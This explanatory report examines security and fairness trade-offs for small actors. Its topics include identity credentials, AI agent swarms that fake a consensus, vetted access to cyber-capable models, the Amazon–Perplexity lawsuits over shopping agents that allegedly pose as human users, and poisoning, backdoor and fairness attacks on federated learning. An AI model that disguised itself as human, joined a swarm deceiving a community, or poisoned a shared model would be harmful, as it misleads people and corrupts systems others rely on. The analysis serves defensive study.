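These ideas are only partly in use in 2026. Login standards already let an agent prove who authorised it. European Union law gives member states until the end of 2026 to offer their residents digital identity wallets. However, a wallet that proves someone's name or age does not by itself limit that person to one account. Some agents apparently don't disclose that they are software. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon makes this complaint about Muse, an assistant that Meta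 launched in September.

Separate pseudonyms would protect privacy less in a marketplace than in a discussion forum, because sellers also have to give a bank account and an address. The system is meant to stop suspended fraudsters from returning under new names, but it would also stop shopkeepers whom the operator suspended unfairly.

Hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity, so a credential based on documents would exclude them. An issuer could scan their irises or fingerprints instead, but people couldn't replace these if the records leaked.

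People can also rent out their credentials. If people with no interest in bicycles would rent theirs out for €20 a month, the chain could get 200 for €4,000 a month. The credential would then work like a registration fee, stopping a saboteur with a few hundred euros but not a large company. Checking the holder's face at every login would make renting harder but reduce privacy further.

An issuer that could refuse or withdraw credentials without giving reasons would dominate everyone who needed them, at least by Pettit's test. Adler and colleagues envisage a range of issuers, including governments and other institutions, which would reduce any one issuer's power. However, with five independent issuers, one person could obtain five credentials. That may be acceptable, since a limit of five identities per person is far better than no limit.

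### Swarms that imitate a majority

Fake accounts used to need people to run them. Someone with thirty accounts tends to repeat phrases and post at the same times of day, which helps moderators spot them. Language models can give each account its own history and way of talking. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of AI agents could coordinate by themselves, join communities and fabricate a consensus.

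A swarm could harm small actors even without a vote. Suppose forty shopkeepers are discussing the clause that lets the chain suspend sellers without giving reasons, and thirty oppose it. Over the previous year, 120 fake shopkeepers have joined the forum and chatted about wheel bearings, and now they all say the clause is harmless. Opposition appears to have fallen from 75% to 19%, and a real shopkeeper might decide that a boycott has no chance. The shops' main defence against the chain is to act together, so misleading them about one another's views could do as much damage as changing the rules.

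Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by people. This suggests that readers would struggle to recognise individual messages from an attacking swarm as AI-written, but not that the swarm would change anyone's mind.

There is much less evidence on whole swarms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), which examines influence operations in Mali and Ethiopia, still describes them as a plausible near-future escalation. It recommends that researchers develop observable signs of a swarm, such as how long accounts persist, how they adapt and how they divide up tasks. Until researchers agree on such signs, estimates of how common swarms are will be little better than guesses.

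The two countries also show why restricting access might be a poor defence. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* notes that the digital platforms open to manipulation have also amplified marginalised voices. It recommends making manipulation harder without closing the platforms, through measures that include support for local media, more openness about moderation, and systems that record where content came from.

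### Vetted access to the strongest models

Security can also be a reason to deny some people access to powerful AI. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can pay to use Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Only vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and security teams and life scientists apply through separate verification programmes.

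The security case is strong. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests earlier in the year, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. With unrestricted access, a criminal could try to use such an attack on thousands of small businesses that had not yet installed the update, and shops without security staff would be among the easiest targets. Anthropic could close the attacker's account, but that would achieve little if the attacker could open another under a new name, which vetting makes harder. According to Axios, OpenAI also gives unrestricted access to its models with advanced cyber capabilities only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

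The worry about competition is also reasonable. A two-person security firm sells the same service as a large one, but it may have no compliance department to handle an application and no record of work for well-known clients. If only the large firm passes the vetting, it can find flaws that the small one can't. The small firm's customers, which are probably small too, may end up with worse protection. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which accompanied the launch of an earlier pair of models in June, acknowledged that the company's safeguards also stopped some harmless requests. A firm outside the programme would therefore lose some legitimate work along with the dangerous kind.

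The size of the disadvantage depends on the business. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. A bicycle shop ordering brake pads would hardly notice the difference, because it has little use for the restricted abilities, such as attacking software. A business in cybersecurity or some kinds of biology is at a larger disadvantage, because its customers pay for those abilities.

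Anthropic has widened access over time. It extended Project Glasswing, an earlier programme for defenders, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Security teams can now apply for advanced cyber abilities on its cheaper models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic charges from $8 for every million tokens a customer sends in and from $40 for every million the model writes, so a small firm may find the vetting a bigger obstacle than the price. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and an independent appeal would help such firms without giving attackers access.

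### Platforms that block outside agents

Amazon has cited security as one reason for keeping other companies' shopping agents off its website. In November 2025 it sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account and browse and buy products. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a product that undermined its advertising.

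In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The courts suspended the order during Perplexity's appeal, so it never took effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the order. Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from 1986 that prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning:

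1. The browser on the customer's own computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant sends a picture of the page to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers tell the assistant what to do next on the page.
4. Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's. The customer accesses Amazon with the help of a tool, and the law covers access by persons, not tools.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using an agent. They wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

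The decision is narrow. It depends on how Comet works, so a court might treat an agent differently if it runs on its developer's servers and contacts Amazon directly. The court did not rule on other legal claims. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in his comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that the court also noted Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. A customer who sends an agent to Amazon might therefore break a contract even if nobody commits a crime.

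On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity, MediaPost reports. Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the assistant. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin notes that both moves rest on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

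Amazon cites security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for blocking Muse (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). The company says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. If an agent's developer held millions of passwords, one break-in could expose all those accounts. An agent that passes for a human also makes it harder for a store to tell an authorised purchase from a thief's. Meta says Muse can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. Perplexity's supporters likewise told the court that Comet keeps passwords on the customer's device.

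Stores have good reason to fear software that hides who is using it. In the same comments on McCarthy's article, Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. As Goldman understands it, RMG gave ticket brokers software for grabbing scarce tickets and relayed their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder to block. A broker who can pose as fifty customers can get around a limit of four tickets per customer, leaving fewer for ordinary fans.

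But Amazon also has commercial reasons to exclude these agents. It has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and is testing an agent called "Buy for Me" that buys from other retailers inside Amazon's app, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*. An independent agent might skip the advertisements and find a lower price elsewhere. In its appeal, Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). One of Amazon's complaints about Muse, that it bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages, has little to do with security.

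The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and three other organisations supported Perplexity. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) warns against giving companies "veto power" over how the public uses information their websites already show to anyone. Goldman sees merit on both sides. He thinks website operators need a right to refuse access so they can repel attacks, but he expects them to claim a broader right than they need.

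Amazon wants outside agents to operate openly and to respect a business's decision about whether to deal with them. Identifiers could meet the first demand by showing which customer sent an agent, so Amazon could apply its limits per customer and investigate fraud. The second demand would let Amazon turn away even an agent that identified itself, stored no passwords and followed every other rule. If developers expect stores to block any agent that identifies itself, they have a reason to disguise their agents, and stores then lose information they need for security.

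Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works well for a small business. A bicycle shop might want to block a chain's agents that copy its prices every minute, and if the shop also turned away customers' agents, those customers could easily buy from another shop. The comparison works less well for a marketplace that many customers and sellers can't easily avoid. The operator of such a marketplace could reasonably be required to say what conduct led it to block an agent and to let the agent's developer or users appeal.

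## Whether filters against attackers silence honest minorities

Knowing who a participant is does not reveal whether its data is honest. This matters when many participants train one shared model, because a single false contribution can harm everyone who uses it. Common defences discard or give less weight to contributions that look unusual, which can include honest ones such as the northern tyre shop's.

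Suppose the sellers want to forecast demand together without showing one another their sales records. They could use federated learning, in which each round of training works as follows:

1. The operator sends every seller the current model.
2. Each seller adjusts its copy to fit its own records better.
3. Each seller sends back the adjustments, known as an update, and keeps the records.
4. The operator combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and changes the shared model accordingly.

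In a poisoning attack, a participant corrupts the model by training on false records or sending a false update. If the operator averages the updates, a single attacker can control the result by sending an update large enough to outweigh all the others. Robust aggregation combines updates so that a limited number of malicious participants cannot control the result.

### Ten reports with two explanations

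A real update contains thousands or even billions of numbers, but one number is enough to show the problem. Suppose ten sellers each report how much the model should raise its forecast of tyre sales in December. Seven report 0 and three report 1. The operator could combine the reports in several ways:

- The mean is 0.3.
- The median, the middle value once the reports are in order, is 0.
- The trimmed mean, which drops the three highest and three lowest reports and averages the other four, is also 0.

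If the three sellers are saboteurs, the median and the trimmed mean correctly give 0. They would still give 0 if the saboteurs had reported 1,000, which would have raised the mean to 300. But if the three are honest northern shops, the right average is 0.3, and both rules wrongly leave their reports out of the result.

The ten reports are identical in the two cases, so any rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both, however clever the algorithm or fast the computer. An answer of 0 is wrong by 0.3 if the three are honest, an answer of 0.3 is wrong by 0.3 if they are malicious, and an answer of 0.15 is wrong by 0.15 either way.

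Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a theorem. For any training method, there are problems on which its error is at least a constant times

δζ² ÷ μ.

Here δ is the fraction of participants that are malicious. ζ² limits how much the honest participants differ, measured as the average squared distance between the model change computed from each one's data and the average of those changes. μ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one. The bound is zero if nobody is malicious or if all the honest participants have the same kind of data, but longer training does not reduce it. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) derives a later bound in the same way, from two problems that produce the same combined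 update but have different solutions.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, found a more exact limit. With *n* participants, of whom *f* are malicious, the error can be at least

(1 ÷ 8μ) × *f* ÷ (*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*) × *G*².

The error is how much the honest participants' average loss exceeds its lowest possible value. A model's loss measures how badly it fits the data. *G*² covers the disagreement among honest participants that remains even at the best shared model, and *B*² measures how much the disagreement can grow as the shared model gets further from the best one.

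The ten reports show where the formula comes from. Suppose the operator knows that exactly three sellers are malicious but not which three. If the malicious sellers sent the 1s, the honest average is 0. If they sent three of the 0s, the honest reports are four 0s and three 1s, which average 0.43. The safest answer is 0.21, halfway between the two averages. If the loss is half the squared distance from a report, then μ is 1, *B* is 0 and *G*² is 0.245. The formula then gives an error of 0.023, which equals the loss from being 0.21 away from the right answer.

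Allouah and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee anything useful unless the malicious fraction is below 1 ÷ (2 + *B*²), so a system can withstand fewer attackers when its honest participants are more varied. When *B* is 0, fewer than half the participants can be malicious. When *B*² is 2, the limit falls to a quarter, and three attackers among ten would be too many.

These are worst cases, and large models can sometimes avoid them. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that training can still reach the best model if one model can fit every honest participant's data and the participants do not differ too much during training. A single number cannot be both 0 and 1, but a model that uses a shop's latitude can predict a December peak in the north and a slump elsewhere. As the model improves, the honest updates become smaller and more alike, which makes an attack easier to spot. However,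 the model must first learn the northern pattern, which it may never do if a filter keeps discarding the northern shops' updates.

### What filters did to unusual participants

Early experiments showed that robust rules could fail even when nobody attacked. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, with 20 honest participants and data in which each digit was rarer than the one before. In a separate test with 25 participants, the five malicious ones copied the updates of one honest participant. A filter cannot distinguish the copies from the genuine updates, so that participant counts six times.

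The table shows the percentage of digits that the model recognised when participants held different kinds of data. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. Centred clipping shortens updates that lie too far from a reference point, then averages all the updates.

| Rule | Rare digits, no attacker | The same, with pairing | Copying attack | The same, with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
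| Ordinary average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Without an attacker, Krum and the median score what a model would score if it learned only the two or three most common digits. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed pairing as the remedy. The server pairs participants at random, averages each pair's updates and applies the robust rule to the averages, which differ less than the individual updates do. But one attacker can corrupt a whole pair's average. With three attackers among ten participants, up to three of the five pairs could be corrupt, and the median would then fail.

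More recent experiments have measured whom the filters reject. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten industrial sites that jointly trained a detector of network attacks, with a different mix of attacks at each site. It tested multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates. The filter was set to withstand three attackers, so it rejected three of the ten updates in every round, even when all ten sites were honest. It accepted updates from the most typical third of sites 93.5% of the time and from the least typical third 40.7% of the time. It kept rejecting the sites with records of rare attacks, which the other sites most needed to learn about.

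A filter's strictness matters as much as its type. With a tight limit on the size of updates, Aljumaily and colleagues' own system accepted 82.4% of updates from typical sites and 33.7% from atypical ones. With a looser limit, it accepted more than 99% from both. The detector also scored slightly higher when nobody attacked, at 0.708 out of 1 compared with 0.690 under multi-Krum.

In this experiment, the looser filter was the fairest to unusual sites but also the easiest to exploit. When three of the ten sites were malicious, its detector scored 0.571, or 0.641 if the system also shortened large updates, while multi-Krum's scored 0.693. The attackers had tailored their method to the looser filter, though, so the test was easier for multi-Krum. Backdoors, hidden patterns that make a detector classify an attack as normal traffic, worked almost every time under the looser filter, compared with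 about 5% of the time under the trimmed mean.

Simulated sites may not differ in the way that real ones do. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) used medical records and images that really came from different hospitals or regions. In a group of four hospitals with heart patients, the smallest, in Switzerland, had 30 patients to train on. Its updates differed most from the others', and the median gave it 49% of an equal share of influence. In a group of six centres with images of skin lesions, the largest had the most unusual updates, and the median cut its influence to 48% of an equal share and raised the smallest's to about 160%. These filters therefore penalise participants with unusual data, who may or may not be small.

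Hospitals that lost influence did not always get a worse model. Among the heart hospitals, the median raised accuracy at the worst-served one from 66.6% to 69.8%. Excluding a hospital completely can be much more harmful. When Malkani trained models without one hospital's data and tested them on that hospital's patients, accuracy fell by up to 34 percentage points for heart disease and 42 for skin lesions.

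Hospitals often weight contributions by the number of patients, which usually improves the average result but can put one participant in control. A weighted median sorts the reports and picks the one at which the running total of weights reaches half, so a participant with more than half the weight always provides that report. The largest skin centre had 53.4% of the training images. Under a weighted median, the shared model became in effect that centre's own model, and accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under a weighted average. The five smaller centres would have lost almost nothing by leaving. A chain with more than half of all sales records could control a marketplace's forecasting model in the same way, even if the operator had chosen the median to prevent anyone from taking over.

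Privacy protection can produce failures that look like a filter's fault. In *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) combined a median filter with random noise that hides individual records. Under strong privacy settings, detection of rare network attacks fell almost to zero, partly because the training steps were too large for noisy data. With smaller steps, the model caught 52.5% of one rare type of attack and 20% of another, although the second figure rests on only five examples. These rates hardly changed when some participants were malicious. The model detected rare attacks much better with the median filter but no privacy noise, so the noise was probably the main cause of the poor detection.

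### Giving more weight to those the model serves badly

Some researchers recommend giving unusual participants more influence, which is the opposite of filtering them out. Agnostic federated learning trains the model for the least favourable mix of participants' data, so the worst-served participants matter most. *q*-fair learning is a milder version that multiplies each participant's update by the model's loss on that participant's data, raised to the power *q*. Suppose the loss is 4 for the northern shop and 1 for a typical shop. Their updates count equally when *q* is 0, but the northern shop's counts four times as much when *q* is 1 and sixteen times as much when *q* is 2.

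An attacker can exploit this rule by pretending that the model serves it badly. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers systems in which each participant multiplies its own update and sends only the result. The northern shop sends an ordinary update multiplied by 4 because the model fits its records badly. A saboteur that the model serves well can also multiply its update by 4. The two updates are then the same size, so the operator cannot tell from size which one is legitimate.

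A filter that rejects large updates would defeat the purpose of the fairness rule. Sun and colleagues tested such a filter on images and news articles against seven kinds of attack. It rejected 22% to 36% of the updates from the worst-served fifth of honest participants, depending on the dataset, and stopped only 61% to 69% of malicious updates.

Their own method, FUSE, uses a small set of examples that the server trusts, 20 for each category that the model must recognise. The server works out how the model would change if trained on each category alone, then tries to reproduce each participant's update as a mixture of those changes. An update from an honest participant with an unusual mix of categories should fit well, even if it is large. FUSE first rejects updates whose total size is implausible, then those that no mixture fits well. It rejected at most 10% of the updates from the worst-served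 honest participants and stopped 86% to 99.8% of malicious ones.

FUSE has weak points. An attacker that kept its updates within the plausible mixtures reduced accuracy on one set of images from 82.4% to 65.6%. On the news articles, FUSE missed one kind of attack entirely and, in its worst case, rejected 68% of the updates from badly served participants. It also needs an estimate of the number of attackers. In one test, the estimate was fixed at four. When there were no attackers, the share of influence that badly served participants kept fell from 84% to 61%, because the server rejected honest participants instead.

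### Attacks on fairness between groups of people

A shared model can also treat groups of people unequally, for example when banks train one to approve loans. The minority at risk is then a group of applicants rather than one of the banks. An attacker might want the model to favour one group while staying accurate overall, since a drop in accuracy would attract attention.

Robust rules offer limited protection against attacks that make a model unfair. In *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (2025), one malicious participant in ten increased the disparity between groups by 9% under the trimmed mean, and two increased it by 13%. The increases were larger, at 17% and 26%, under FairFed, a rule designed to make models fairer. Combining robust rules with fairness methods does not necessarily help. *PFAttack* (2024) describes an attack that still made the model unfair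 when the server used FairFed and another fairness method together with the trimmed mean, the median or Krum.

FairFed looks at the gap between each participant's unfairness and the overall level, so an attacker can keep its influence by staying close to that level. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, proposed a rule in August 2026 that uses each participant's own unfairness score instead. The score is the difference between two groups in how often the model approves people who deserve approval. If a bank's model approves 90% of creditworthy men and 70% of creditworthy women, the bank's score is 0.2. Each bank's weight is proportional to

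η − (the bank's score),

where η ("eta") is a number slightly above 1. Suppose η is 1.01 and three banks have scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Subtracting gives 0.91, 0.91 and 0.21, so the first two banks each get 45% of the weight and the third gets 10%. If η were 1.32, the third would get 18%. The server also shortens any update longer than a fixed limit, so a bank cannot make up for a low weight by sending an enormous update. The furthest a bank can move the model in one round is its weight times that limit.

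Trivedi and colleagues proved that a bank's weight always falls as its score rises, if the other scores stay the same. They also proved that every bank keeps some weight and that a biased bank always gets less weight than it would with a score of zero. A computer has checked the proofs. The first result extends to groups of attackers that work together. These results guarantee that a more biased participant has less influence over the final model, but not that the model is fairer.

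In tests with three participants, Fairis worked when the attacker was clearly more biased than the others. On credit card data from Taiwan, the attacker's model lost only about half a percentage point of accuracy, too little to attract suspicion, but Fairis cut the attacker's weight from an equal share of 33.3% to 19.8%. On census data about incomes, the honest participants' models were already very unfair, so a mild attacker looked better than average and Fairis gave it a weight of 34.3%, slightly more than an equal share.

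FairFed's weakness also mattered less than it might seem. On German credit data, an attacker raised its weight to 34.9%, slightly above an equal share, by matching the overall level of unfairness. But the honest participants had scores of zero, so the attacker had to give up most of its bias to match them.

Fairis has a much more serious limitation, because it assumes that participants report their scores truthfully. An attacker willing to corrupt the model would presumably also lie about its score, and reporting zero would earn it the largest possible weight. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using cryptographic proofs that participants calculated their scores correctly, but they have not yet built them. Even truthful scores can mislead, as in a case the researchers constructed where every participant's score is zero but the score for all the data together is 0.98.

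The rule could also disadvantage small honest banks, because their scores are less reliable. If a bank has records of only six creditworthy women, one wrong rejection lowers its approval rate for them by about 17 percentage points. A large bank with the same model would have a much steadier score.

### Information that could separate honest from malicious

A system can treat honest minorities and attackers differently only if it uses information besides the updates they send. Otherwise, it can drop the requirement that one answer suit everyone, or accept some error and limit how large that error can be.

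With personalised models, participants no longer have to share a single answer. In *Ditto* (2020), each participant helps train a shared model and also trains its own. Training fits the participant's model to its own data, with a penalty for differing from the shared model. Suppose the shared forecast is 0, the northern shop's records point to 1, and the penalty has a quarter of the weight given to fitting the records. The shop's own model then settles at 0.8, while a typical shop's stays at 0. The operator can still use a robust rule for the shared model, so an attacker gains little. In *Ditto*'s experiments, the personalised models were about as accurate as those from other methods, or more accurate, and accuracy varied slightly less between participants.

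The extra information here is that each shop knows its own records are genuine, and it does not need to convince anyone else. But a shop needs enough compute to train its own model, and the model will be less reliable if the shop has only a few records. The other sellers also learn nothing from the northern shop, so a second shop opening in the north would start with a forecast of 0.

Trusted reference data lets the operator check whether an update improves the model. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses such data and works even if only one participant is honest. FUSE and Aljumaily and colleagues' system also depend on trusted reference data. The data must come from outside the training process. When Aljumaily and colleagues instead used the previous round's combined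 update as the reference, two attackers among ten sites gradually took control of that reference. The system then rejected 85% of honest updates, and the detector became useless.

Whoever chooses the reference data decides what counts as normal. If the operator collects it only from southern shops, the northern shop's update will make the forecasts for those shops worse and may look like sabotage. Since 20 examples is not many, the northern shop could offer some of its own records, but a saboteur could offer invented ones. Delivery notes or supplier invoices might convince the operator that the shop's records are genuine. A small shop could supply these more easily than extra compute, although it would have to reveal some of the records that federated learning was supposed to keep private.

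Another approach is to group participants with similar updates and train a separate model for each group. This relies on several participants independently reporting the same unusual pattern. Three northern shops could form a group, but a single northern shop would have no group to join. Small groups are also easy to take over, since three saboteurs who imitated the three northern shops would make up half of their group. *FLARE* (2025) points out that some versions assume the largest group is the honest one. Such a rule would exclude all the northern shops.

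The operator could instead verify each participant's identity and limit how far any one of them can move the model. If the operator counts any report above 0.5 as 0.5, the mean of the ten reports is 0.15, the compromise that is equally wrong in both cases. Without identity checks, the three saboteurs could pose as thirty sellers and raise the mean to 0.41. Most shops can prove they are registered businesses, so an identity check is probably the easiest requirement for small actors to meet, except for those without official documents.

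Malkani's results support limits of this kind. When everyone was honest, centred clipping with equal weights changed average accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in two of the three medical groups and raised it by 2.5 points among the heart hospitals. When the largest participant attacked, the attack itself reduced accuracy by no more than 2.9 points for heart disease and skin lesions, but by 8.7 points in a group of six regions with breast cancer data. Equal weights also have a drawback, because large hospitals' data is usually more informative. When every hospital was honest and the server used an ordinary average, weighting by size raised the average result by 0.6 to 5.2 points.
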